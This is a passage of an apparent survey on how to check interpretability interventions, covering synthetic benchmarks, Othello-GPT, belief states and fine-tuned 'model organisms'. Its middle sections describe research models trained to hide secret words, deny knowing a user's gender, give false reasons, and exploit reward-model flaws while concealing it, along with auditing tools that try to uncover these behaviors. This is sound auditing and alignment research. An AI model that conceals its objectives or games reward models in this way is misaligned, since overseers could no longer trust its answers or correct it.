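Gupta and colleagues used the benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found little difference. But they noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Some of the weak results of gradient-based methods may therefore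 be due to how these networks were made.

Such networks are also hard to produce. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the same training to 30 further candidates and kept only the 8 that passed their check.

### Activations built from known directions

Researchers can test a method for finding directions without using a network. They can choose a large set of directions, or features, switch on a few at a time with random strengths, and add them up to make an artificial activation. They can then calculate the correct edit. To switch a feature off, they subtract its strength times its direction.

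In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built such a system with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once. About two-thirds of all the features belong to a hierarchy in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Some features also tend to occur together.

Five types of SAE, each with 4,096 directions, were trained and then tested on how well each direction indicated whether its best-matching feature was active. The test used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of a direction's detections that were right and the share of the feature's occurrences that it detected. The best type reached about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. So an ordinary probe can find a variable well when the variable lies along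 one direction and the labels are right.

Matching pursuit SAEs reproduced the activations best but were poor at finding the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs' reconstructions improved while their match to the true features got worse. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not enough reason to trust an SAE's directions.

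Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a larger gap with 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each SAE also had 3,200 directions, and its target number of active features matched the true average of 20. Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if its cosine with some SAE direction was more than 0.8.

When all features were equally frequent, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. It uses a fixed number of directions for each activation, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Because TopK succeeded, the other three can't have failed for lack of information in the data.

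With more realistic frequencies, where a few features are common and most are rare, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

Even a recovered direction can work poorly for an edit. If its cosine with the true direction is 0.8, moving the activation one unit along the recovered direction moves it only 0.8 units along the true one, so the edit is incomplete. The activation also moves 0.6 units at right angles to the true direction, where other features may lie, so the edit is not selective.

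Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, whose true features are unknown. They compared normal SAEs with SAEs whose directions were constrained to stay close to random starting values. In one editing test, changing the country associated with "Paris" should leave its language unchanged. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the constrained SAE scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72. With completely fixed random directions, the score fell to between 0.55 and 0.56.

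The editing test learns which SAE features to transfer, so it selects them by their effect, like the fitted patches discussed earlier. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some combination can produce the desired edit even if no single direction represents a country. The scores are still somewhat informative, because the normal SAEs edited significantly better than the baselines in 20 of 30 comparisons across all models.

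### Which scores track the truth

Known features also make it possible to test the tests. SAEBench is a standard collection of scores for SAEs, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked three of them on 35 SAEs trained on the SynthSAEBench data:

- Sparse probing measures how well a probe can detect a concept from a few SAE features.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several classes, removes the SAE features that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more this affects that probe than the others.
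- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two concepts always occur together. It then removes the SAE features most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.

The last two closely resemble completeness and selectivity, because both use probes to judge the result of an intervention. Chanin correlated each score with the SAEs' true quality, defined as the average cosine between an SAE's directions and the true directions matched to them. As a control, he repeated two of the tests on rare features that the SAEs were too small to include. A good score should show no positive correlation on those features.

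| Score | SAE features used or removed | Correlation with true quality | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | none |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | none |

Sparse probing did reasonably well. TPP correlated more strongly with quality on the features it should have been insensitive to. SCR depended on how many features Chanin removed, and even with the usual 10 removed, it ranked an SAE built from the exact true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

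The exact correlations depend on the artificial data, and SCR's correlation at the usual setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the same system. But Chanin found a similar fault in a real model. With 500 features removed, TPP and SCR scores both got worse during training on Gemma-2-2B activations, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Anyone who judges an intervention by how probes respond should therefore first check that the score ranks an intervention known to be perfect highest.

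### Othello-GPT and the board it never sees

In some trained networks, the rules of the task determine the hidden variable. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. The network received only the names of the squares that players had chosen, without the board or the rules, but anyone who knows the rules can work out the board position from the moves.

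After the network trained on 20 million random games, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization doesn't explain this, because the rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues left an opening out of the training games and included it in the test.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

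To test whether the network uses this representation, Li and colleagues edited single squares. They adjusted the activation at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe's output showed, for example, a black disc instead of a white one. The change in the probe's output alone would be the circular check described earlier, but they also compared the network's predictions with the moves that are legal on the edited board. In Othello, a player must trap at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another of their own. If a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, black can play on the empty square. If the white disc turns black, that move is no longer legal unless it traps a disc in another line.

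The edits could change the predicted moves to fit the altered board, which is much stronger evidence than the probe's output alone. A single edit was not enough because later layers partly restored the original board from information the edit had not changed, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit at every following layer up to the last. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because the last layers may already encode the legal moves, and a probe there could infer the board from them. Pushing that probe's output toward another board would then change the predicted moves directly.

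Later work corrected the claim about linearity. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that the network does represent the board linearly and that editing along the linear directions changes its behavior, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts. Their probes classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. If a disc is coded as +1 when it belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise, and the turn is coded as +1 for black and −1 for white, then the disc's color is the product of the two, which a linear probe can't compute. The first probes failed because of how the discs were labeled, even though the experimenters knew the true board at every moment.

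The network may not track the board at all. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarizes work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of the network trained on championship games. This version may accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games if someone replaces even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games doesn't treat identical boards differently. The rules determine the state of the board but not whether a given network represents it, whereas in a Tracr network the program determines both.

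The Othello board is especially useful for checking changes that the model's next move wouldn't reveal, such as flipping a disc without affecting which moves are legal next. Researchers can still compare a probe's reading with the true board, and the flip may affect a later move. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has language models generate two moves in a row instead of one. Running this test after an edit could catch some of the delayed effects.

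### Belief states

Othello has one correct board at each moment. In other tasks, the network's input leaves the hidden state uncertain, but probability theory determines how likely each possible state is given that input. These probabilities are closer to a variable like confidence than a board position is.

For example, a machine might have two hidden states, A and B. It prints 0 80% of the time in state A and 20% of the time in state B, and after each symbol it has a 90% chance of staying in the same state. An observer who initially considers both states equally likely and then sees a 0 should give A a probability of 80%. The machine may then switch states, so the probability that it is in A for the next symbol is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. This number is the observer's belief state. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 64%.

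With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, which we can draw as a point in a triangle. For some machines, such as the Mess3 process, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol from Mess3. A linear projection of its final activations, fitted to the calculated beliefs, closely reproduced the fractal.

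Two beliefs can imply the same next symbol but different later ones, so a belief can contain information that the next prediction doesn't reveal. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same linear geometry in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a summary forward.

These results show that researchers can decode the belief, but they don't show that researchers can edit it. An experiment could test this by changing the belief in A from 74% to 26% in the two-state example, which should lower the probability of another 0 from 64% to 36%.

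Theory gives the right belief for an ordinary run, but the right state after an edit also depends on how the network computes that belief. If the next symbol is a 0, the observer's belief in A should be 57% with the edit and 84% without it. A recurrent network that carries its belief forward should end up at 57%. A transformer might return to 84% because, as Cao and colleagues describe, its attention layers build up the belief by adding small corrections from each earlier symbol, and the edit didn't change those symbols. A return to 84% would not mean that the edit had failed at the edited position.

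### From artificial systems to language models

If a method fails on an artificial system that meets its assumptions, there is little reason to expect it to work on a language model. SAEs assume that activations are sums of a few directions, and the synthetic activations are built that way, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Because the data is linear by construction, a failure on it can't be explained by the common defense of SAEs that language models may not represent everything linearly.

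A method that fails on an artificial system may still work on a language model. The artificial system can be harder in some respect, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap. A failure can also come from an oddity of the construction, such as the tiny gradients in Gupta and colleagues' networks. Lindner and colleagues point out that a method might also rely on properties of trained networks that compiled ones lack.

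Successes on artificial systems transfer less well to real models. TopK's recovery rate fell from 99.9% to 43% when Korznikov and colleagues changed only how often each feature occurred. They also found that TopK SAEs trained on real activations had no clear advantage over versions with frozen random parts. They suspect that TopK's earlier success was an artifact of the simple setup, but this is less certain because they judged the real SAEs by the same scores they had shown to be poor evidence of recovery.

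The reason a success may not transfer is usually something that the designers built in:

| System | What is known | What the design makes easier or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr network | Every variable's value and location | Each variable has its own directions and a single value that later layers use |
| Network trained to follow a circuit | Which component carries each variable | One small task per network; the direction inside the component is unknown |
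| Synthetic activations | Every direction and strength | Everything is linear, and no later layers exist that could use a variable |
| Othello-GPT | The true board | The rules are exact, and every move is on record |
| Network trained on a hidden process | The correct belief | The process has only a few states |

An intervention that flips grammatical number could work perfectly in a network compiled by Tracr and still fail in a language model that stores a second copy of that variable elsewhere. For this reason, Lindner and colleagues describe success on compiled models as a minimum bar.

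Researchers can make the test harder by adding one complication at a time. To test a method for changing the subject's grammatical number, they could compile a small agreement program, rotate its activations so that each variable is spread across several entries, and add a spelling variable that usually matches the number. They could then add a second copy of the number that later layers use when the first copy disagrees with the text. If the method works until they add the second copy, they know to look for a similar copy in the language model. If it works with every complication, it might still fail in the language model because of one they did not include.

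## Tests on language models with a deliberately planted behavior

Researchers can fine-tune an ordinary language model (train it further) until it follows a rule, keeps a secret or acts on a false belief that they chose. Such a model is called a model organism. Because the researchers know which outputs reveal what they planted, they can withhold those outputs and check whether a method can find or change the planted variable without them.

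A language model with a planted behavior provides less ground truth than a compiled network, because training fixes the behavior but not the internal form of the variable. Suppose we train a model to answer "yes" if logging is off and oversight is low, and "no" otherwise. One network might represent the two conditions separately and then combine them. Another might add up the evidence for both and compare the sum with a threshold, and a third might have memorized the four combinations. All three give the same answers. A researcher who edits the representation of "logging is off" knows from the rule how the answer should change, but not whether the network has such a representation at that layer. If the edit fails, the cause could be the method or a wrong assumption about the network.

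Most studies of this kind test whether a method can find a planted variable, not whether it can change one. But researchers can use the same methods to check an intervention.

### A hidden decision rule

If people can learn a planted rule by asking the model about it, a tool that seems to reveal the rule may only have helped them ask better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to exclude this possibility. Each input has ten named fields, such as the price range of a car or whether logging is on, and the model answers yes or no. The hidden rule is a decision tree of depth one to four. In a tree of depth three, every path tests the same three fields, possibly in a different order, before reaching an answer.

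They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each on 100,000 examples of a randomly drawn rule. A third of the models learned to give only the answer, a third learned to add the true reason, and a third learned to add a false reason that names only fields the rule ignores. An AI agent then received ten inputs with the model's answers, and in some conditions also the output of one interpretability tool for those inputs. It had to state the rule, which a second AI model applied to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

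| What the agent received besides the ten answers | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No agent: a program that searches for matching trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

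Gradients, which measure how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each field, and relevance patching, a related method, were the only tools that clearly beat using the ten answers alone. Neither the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer, nor sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped. When the models gave true reasons, asking them for their reasons worked best.

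The program in the last row did about as well as the agent with gradients, which makes the gains look smaller. It had no access to the model's internals and only searched for decision trees that fit the ten answers, though it had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree. Gradients did help the agent identify which fields mattered. On models without reasons, the agent's F1 score for naming the right fields was 78% with relevance patching and 62% without any tool, and the program scored 68%. For trees of depth four, relevance patching raised this score from 34% to 57% but raised correct predictions only from 57% to 61%. Such a tree contains 15 separate tests, so the agent can identify all four fields and still not know most of the rule.

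Zhong and colleagues also examined what each tool's scores depended on in 80 of the models. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores but only 2% in logit lens scores, where 47% depended on which field it was. The logit lens mostly reflected what the input was about, regardless of what the model did with it. A researcher who used it to check an edit could therefore see a field's representation change and learn little about the model's decision.

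### Secrets and hidden objectives

Other model organisms are trained to conceal a fact instead of a rule. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints. Over ten prompts per model, the top guess from the logit lens was right at least once for 35% of the models, and one of its top five guesses was right for 75%. But another language model identified the word from the hints alone for 95% of them. Because their outputs reveal the word, these models are a poor stand-in for a variable that no output reveals.

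A model organism in a later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), is closer to that case. The researchers trained some models to answer personal questions as if the user were a woman and others as if the user were a man, and trained all of them to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The gender shows in some answers and not in others. Starting the model's reply with words like "My secret is" and letting it continue revealed the gender in more than 90% of trials. The logit lens and SAEs also helped, but less. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using what it has learned about the user, so its activations contain the secret in only some refusals.

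A hidden objective is harder to identify than a single fact. In an experiment at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Reward models score a model's answers during training. Three of the teams found the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents that describe 52 such flaws, for example a preference for answers that recommend movies. They then rewarded it for exploiting all but five of the flaws, and it came to exploit those five too. Those five are a more informative readout than the others because the model was never rewarded for exploiting them and had to rely on what it learned from the documents.

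In this replica, one SAE feature was active when the model exploited several quite different flaws. In the original Llama model, the feature was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry terms, so a label based on that model would have been misleading. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. They trained each behavior in with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to teach the model not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified its behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. Tools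 that use internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by about four percentage points with the stronger training.

These rates depend on the agent as well as the tool. An SAE revealed features about competitive programming in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and missed the behavior.

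The most important result for interventions came from steering toward honesty, which reduced the agent's success to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to misbehavior they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues could recognize these confessions as false because they knew what they had planted. In an ordinary model, the same confessions might have looked like evidence that the steering had made the model more honest. Their knowledge still had limits, because the original model may have had quirks that nobody planted.

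### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Planting a variable can make it unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms, including secret-word models and models with false beliefs about baking. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five positions. This average difference was related to the planted topic even though the text was not. When they added it to the activations of a model trained to love cats, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about "cat coffee".

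An AI agent with access to these differences and five prompts identified at least the general topic for 91% of the models. With 50 prompts but without the differences, it did so for 39%. Broad fine-tuning for chat left little or no trace of this kind.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its error by representing "baking" all the time. Consistent with this, removing the difference made models worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts and made two of three models better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text largely removed the trace, but the models then absorbed the false facts less well. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem with the first version of their secret-word and gender models, on which tools that use a model's internals were unrealistically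 effective, so they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat data.

The trace can also reach the output. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the next-word scores of a fine-tuned model with those of its original. For a model whose secret word was "smile", the comparison turned up words like "selfies". So a researcher may believe that a planted variable has no effect on the output in some context when it slightly changes the next-word scores there.

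### One behavior, seven ways of planting it

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They planted three quirks in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B: false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Six of their seven methods add training after the model's original training, using example conversations, documents that contain the quirk, or pairs of a better and a worse answer (direct preference optimization, or DPO), each with or without unrelated data. The seventh method builds the quirk into the preference data from OLMo's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behavior might arise in practice.

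This gave 61 models. Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 student models by distillation, in which a clean model learns from the responses of a teacher model that already has the quirk. The teacher and student always had different architectures.

A model that shows a quirk more often may be easier to read for that reason alone. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on prompts that should trigger it. For nearly all versions, the rate was within six percentage points of the rate for the version made with the seventh method. On unrelated prompts, the trained models showed the quirk in at most 1% of responses.

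Large differences remained. Activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words, led to the right quirk in an average of 41.1% of attempts on the trained models and 16.3% on the students. For models made with the seventh method, the rate was 10.8%. Among students, the rate was 28.9% when their teachers had learned from conversations and 5.6% when their teachers had learned from preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the usual fine-tuning data makes a quirk easier to read, and that students don't show this effect because they learn from a teacher's otherwise normal responses.

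Matching makes it unlikely that the hard-to-read models had weaker quirks. The order of the training data probably doesn't explain the difference either, because reshuffling it changed little, though the researchers tried this only for the cake facts. But models with equal rates can follow different rules. A model that mentions submarines with 70% probability on every military prompt has the same rate as one that always mentions them on 70% of those prompts and never on the rest. An edit that removes the quirk might look quite different in the two models. Matching also doesn't equalize the training's other effects on the models.

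Mixing in unrelated data was less reliable than the work on activation differences had suggested. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, mixing clearly lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined these side effects in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. In one example, two models with the false cake facts show the quirk equally often, but one repeats itself when asked an ordinary question. They propose that a model organism should show the planted behavior only when triggered, keep its general knowledge and conversational ability, and produce reasoning and activations that resemble the original model's on unrelated text.

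By these criteria, the Pando models trained without reasons were in poor condition. In a sample of 80, conversational quality was 86% of the original model's level, and the score for natural reasoning was 47%. Both improved when Wang and colleagues retrained the same rules with DPO. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that regained the most knowledge and conversational ability, so its poor results in Pando may come partly from damage to the models. The silence of these models is also partly an artifact, since some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reason when asked for one.

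They found a similar pattern in 19 of the OLMo models from the *Lottery* study. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and conversational quality (0.61).

This seems to conflict with the findings of Szablewski and colleagues, whose more realistic models were mostly harder to read. The conflict arises partly because one team judges realism by how the behavior got into the model and the other by how little else changed. A model could be realistic in both senses, and neither result shows how readable it would be.

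The clearest evidence that realistic training hides a quirk also comes from different tools, activation oracles and steering, whereas the correlations in the OLMo models are for the logit lens. The logit lens gave at least one contrary result, for Italian food. The 19 OLMo models also carry three different quirks, so a quirk that is both easy to read and easy to plant without damage could produce such a correlation unless models are compared only with others that have the same quirk.

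Wang and colleagues got mixed results when they studied new model organisms with biases in medical decisions using the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. Among models with a racial bias, the lens revealed more about the bias in those with better medical accuracy. Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those with better conversational quality. These findings are correlations, so they don't show that repairing a model would make it easier or harder to read.

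The two teams' results also leave it unclear whether mixing helps. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data, which made the models' reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. They prefer to train with DPO and then average the weights with the original model's. In one model with an age bias, reducing the weight change from fine-tuning to 80% of its size did not measurably weaken the bias.

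### Planting a readout

These studies plant a new variable. To check an intervention on a variable that a model already has, researchers could plant only a readout for it. For the number of the subject in "the boy with the keys opened the door", the protocol could look like this:

1. Fine-tune the model so that, after a rare code word at the end of a sentence, it writes "red" if the subject is singular and "blue" if it is plural. Without the code word, it should behave as before.
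2. Tune the intervention on sentences without the code word. Choose its layer, direction and strength without looking at any colors.
3. Freeze the intervention, add the code word to new sentences, and count how often the color changes as it should. Compare this with a sham run and with random vectors of the same length.
4. To measure selectivity, plant a second code word that reveals the subject's gender, and check that this answer stays the same.

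Step 2 never uses the colors, so the score is not circular, as it would be if the intervention were fitted to its own readout. In a left-to-right model, the intervention at "boy" makes exactly the same change whether or not the code word appears later.

The protocol still assumes that an intervention that changes the planted readout also changes the variable where the readout is absent, in both the fine-tuned model and the original. Fine-tuning can break this assumption by adding a second copy of the subject's number that only the colors depend on. An intervention that changes only this copy would get a perfect score, while one that changes only the number the model normally uses would seem to fail. Fine-tuning could also make the variable so strong at every position that almost any method would find it, as happened with the planted topics.

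One safeguard is to freeze every layer up to and including the intervention layer and train only the later ones. The activation at "boy" is then the same as in the original model, so fine-tuning can't have added a new copy of the variable there. But the later layers could learn to use information that the original model ignores. The planted readout would then be a validation probe built from transformer layers. Like any other probe, it could confuse number with spelling, and it wouldn't show that the original model uses the variable.

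For grammatical number, researchers can test the transfer assumption because present-tense verbs provide a natural readout. If the interventions that change "red" to "blue" are the same ones that change "locks" to "lock", the planted readout probably depends on the right variable. Researchers can't make this comparison for a variable like confidence, and to plant a readout for it, they would need examples where they already know the model's confidence.

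The closest evidence on transfer comes from probes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes to detect the correct answer on Alice's prompts only, then applied them to Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than those used for training.

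Transfer was most reliable in the middle layers. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the wrong answer that the model was about to give. The wording of the prompts also mattered. On Mistral 7B, average recovery across probing methods fell from 63% with a single prompt format to 41% with a mixture. An intervention may transfer less well than a probe because it has to change something that the later layers use.

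Researchers could test an intervention directly on the models that hide the user's gender. They could tune it on replies in which the model denies knowing the gender, then score it on multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on the gender. Only some of those replies contain the secret, so they would first have to find out which ones to avoid tuning the intervention on activations that don't contain the variable. Because the training method affects readability so much, they should also plant the readout in several ways and check that the resulting models answer equally accurately before any intervention. If the same intervention succeeds in one version and fails in another, its score depends more on how the readout was planted than on the variable.

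## Tests by predicted consequences elsewhere

If the model already uses the variable for something else, researchers can test the intervention there without planting a readout. Suppose they change the number of "boy" in "the boy with the keys opened the door". The verb is "opened" either way, but later text can reveal the change. If the model now represents the subject as plural, the next sentence should be more likely to start with "They" than with "He", and the answer to "Did one person open the door, or several?" should change. Later text should still treat the subject as male and the keys as plural. Researchers can write down these predictions before they run the model, and each one that fails counts against the claim that the intervention changed the subject's number and nothing else.

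### Construct validity

Psychologists developed this kind of test because they can't observe traits like anxiety directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) proposed judging a questionnaire by the theory of the trait it should measure. If the theory predicts that anxious people sleep badly before exams and that anxiety has little to do with vocabulary, scores on an anxiety questionnaire should correlate with poor sleep before exams and hardly at all with vocabulary. Cronbach and Meehl called the set of such relations a nomological network. No single relation defines the trait, but a questionnaire becomes more credible as more of the predicted relations hold.

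A prediction based on a questionnaire can fail for three reasons: the questionnaire doesn't measure the trait, the theory is wrong, or the study was a poor test of it. The same reasons apply to predictions about interventions on a model, where the second is easy to forget. For example, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that the 16 models they tested don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. The models also have a separate signal for statements that are neither, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. A researcher who steers a model away from "true" will probably predict that it treats more statements as false. The steering could instead move the model toward "neither", and the prediction would fail even though the intervention had worked.

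Predicting the consequences of an intervention requires a theory of what the variable means. *Xeno-Interpretability* argues that models may use distinctions for which people have no concept. If a variable encodes such a distinction, nobody could derive the consequences of changing it from its meaning.

### Replacing an unspoken intermediate answer

The hidden variable in a two-step question has unusually clear consequences. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first identify the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the model's features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* recounts.

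Getting the predicted answer is much better evidence than a changed answer alone. A disturbance could turn "Austin" into thousands of other words, and only one of them is the capital of California. The test is weaker when few answers are plausible. For example, Hugging Face's *J-Space* uses the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. If researchers replace "spider" with "ant" in the model and the answer changes from eight to six, chance is harder to rule out.

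*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) builds this distinction into its scoring. A model looks up made-up names in a list of facts and writes down each step. Researchers then patch in a different intermediate answer. They count the step as causal only if the final answer is the one that follows from the new intermediate, and they count any other new answer as disruption. The design includes four controls:

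- The same patch at a random place outside the steps should not produce the predicted answer.
- A name that is missing from the list should not either, because nothing follows from it.
- A patch made after the model has answered should change nothing.
- A patch to the fact in the prompt should change the answer, which shows that the setup can detect an effect.

These steps are part of the visible text, but the same controls would work for unspoken ones.

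*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a more precise way to swap intermediate answers. It uses the Jacobian lens, which gives every word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Moving the activation along a word's direction makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. To replace France with China, researchers measure the activation's projections onto the two words' directions, exchange the two values and write them back. The swap leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged, but it also changes anything else the model stores along those two directions.

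*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, describes two ways such a swap could succeed without two-step reasoning. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might combine a general direction for French things with another for capitals, so replacing France removes something "Paris" directly depends on. Or the directions for France and Paris might be similar, so a change along the first is also a smaller change along the second.

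Under either explanation, swapping the final answer should work at least about as well as swapping the country. In the middle layers of Anthropic's model, swapping the country worked significantly better, so the reviewer considers these explanations unlikely. But in a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well for some prompts, so the explanations may still be right for some questions or models.

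More questions about the same swap would help to separate the explanations. Suppose researchers replace Portugal with Spain in questions about "the country whose capital is Lisbon":

| Question | Without the swap | If Portugal became Spain | If the swap only favors Spanish things |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is its main language? | Portuguese | Spanish | Spanish |
| What is its currency? | Euro | Euro | Euro |
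| With which country does it share its longest border? | Spain | Portugal | Spain |
| Which city does the question name? | Lisbon | Lisbon | Lisbon or Madrid |

The obvious question, about language, doesn't distinguish the two explanations, but the border question does, because a successful swap should make "Spain" a less likely answer.

### When the model fails to draw the consequence

A correct swap can still leave the final answer unchanged. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) studies transformers trained on a simple two-step task. Researchers took the activation in which the model had computed the intermediate answer and inserted it where the second step takes its input. For combinations unlike those in training, the model never produced the final answer. It had learned to output the intermediate answer and to use it as input, but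 not to treat the output and input forms as the same thing. Adding training examples in which the model just repeats its input addressed the problem.

Researchers should choose questions that the model can already answer for both values. If it can't name the capital of the state containing Los Angeles, they can learn little about the intervention from a failed swap from Texas to California.

Researchers can also test a prediction that the final answer will not change. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the intermediate answer's activation at layer 5 with one for the same entity from a different context. If the two activations encode the entity in the same way, the final answer should stay the same. If it changes, a swap between two different entities is also hard to interpret, because the change of context alone could have altered the answer.

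*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers another possible explanation for successful swaps, in which a model recalls several related entities at the last word, including possible final answers, and then selects one without going through the steps in order. Putting California in place of Texas would then only make "Sacramento" easier to recall. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found that models did work step by step in controlled tasks, so whether a model does this may depend on the task. A successful swap is good evidence that something about the state changed, but weaker evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate answer.

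### Edited facts and what follows from them

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a model's weights, so the edit is in place for every text the model processes. If researchers edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy and give directions to it from the Colosseum, but it should still place the Louvre in Paris.

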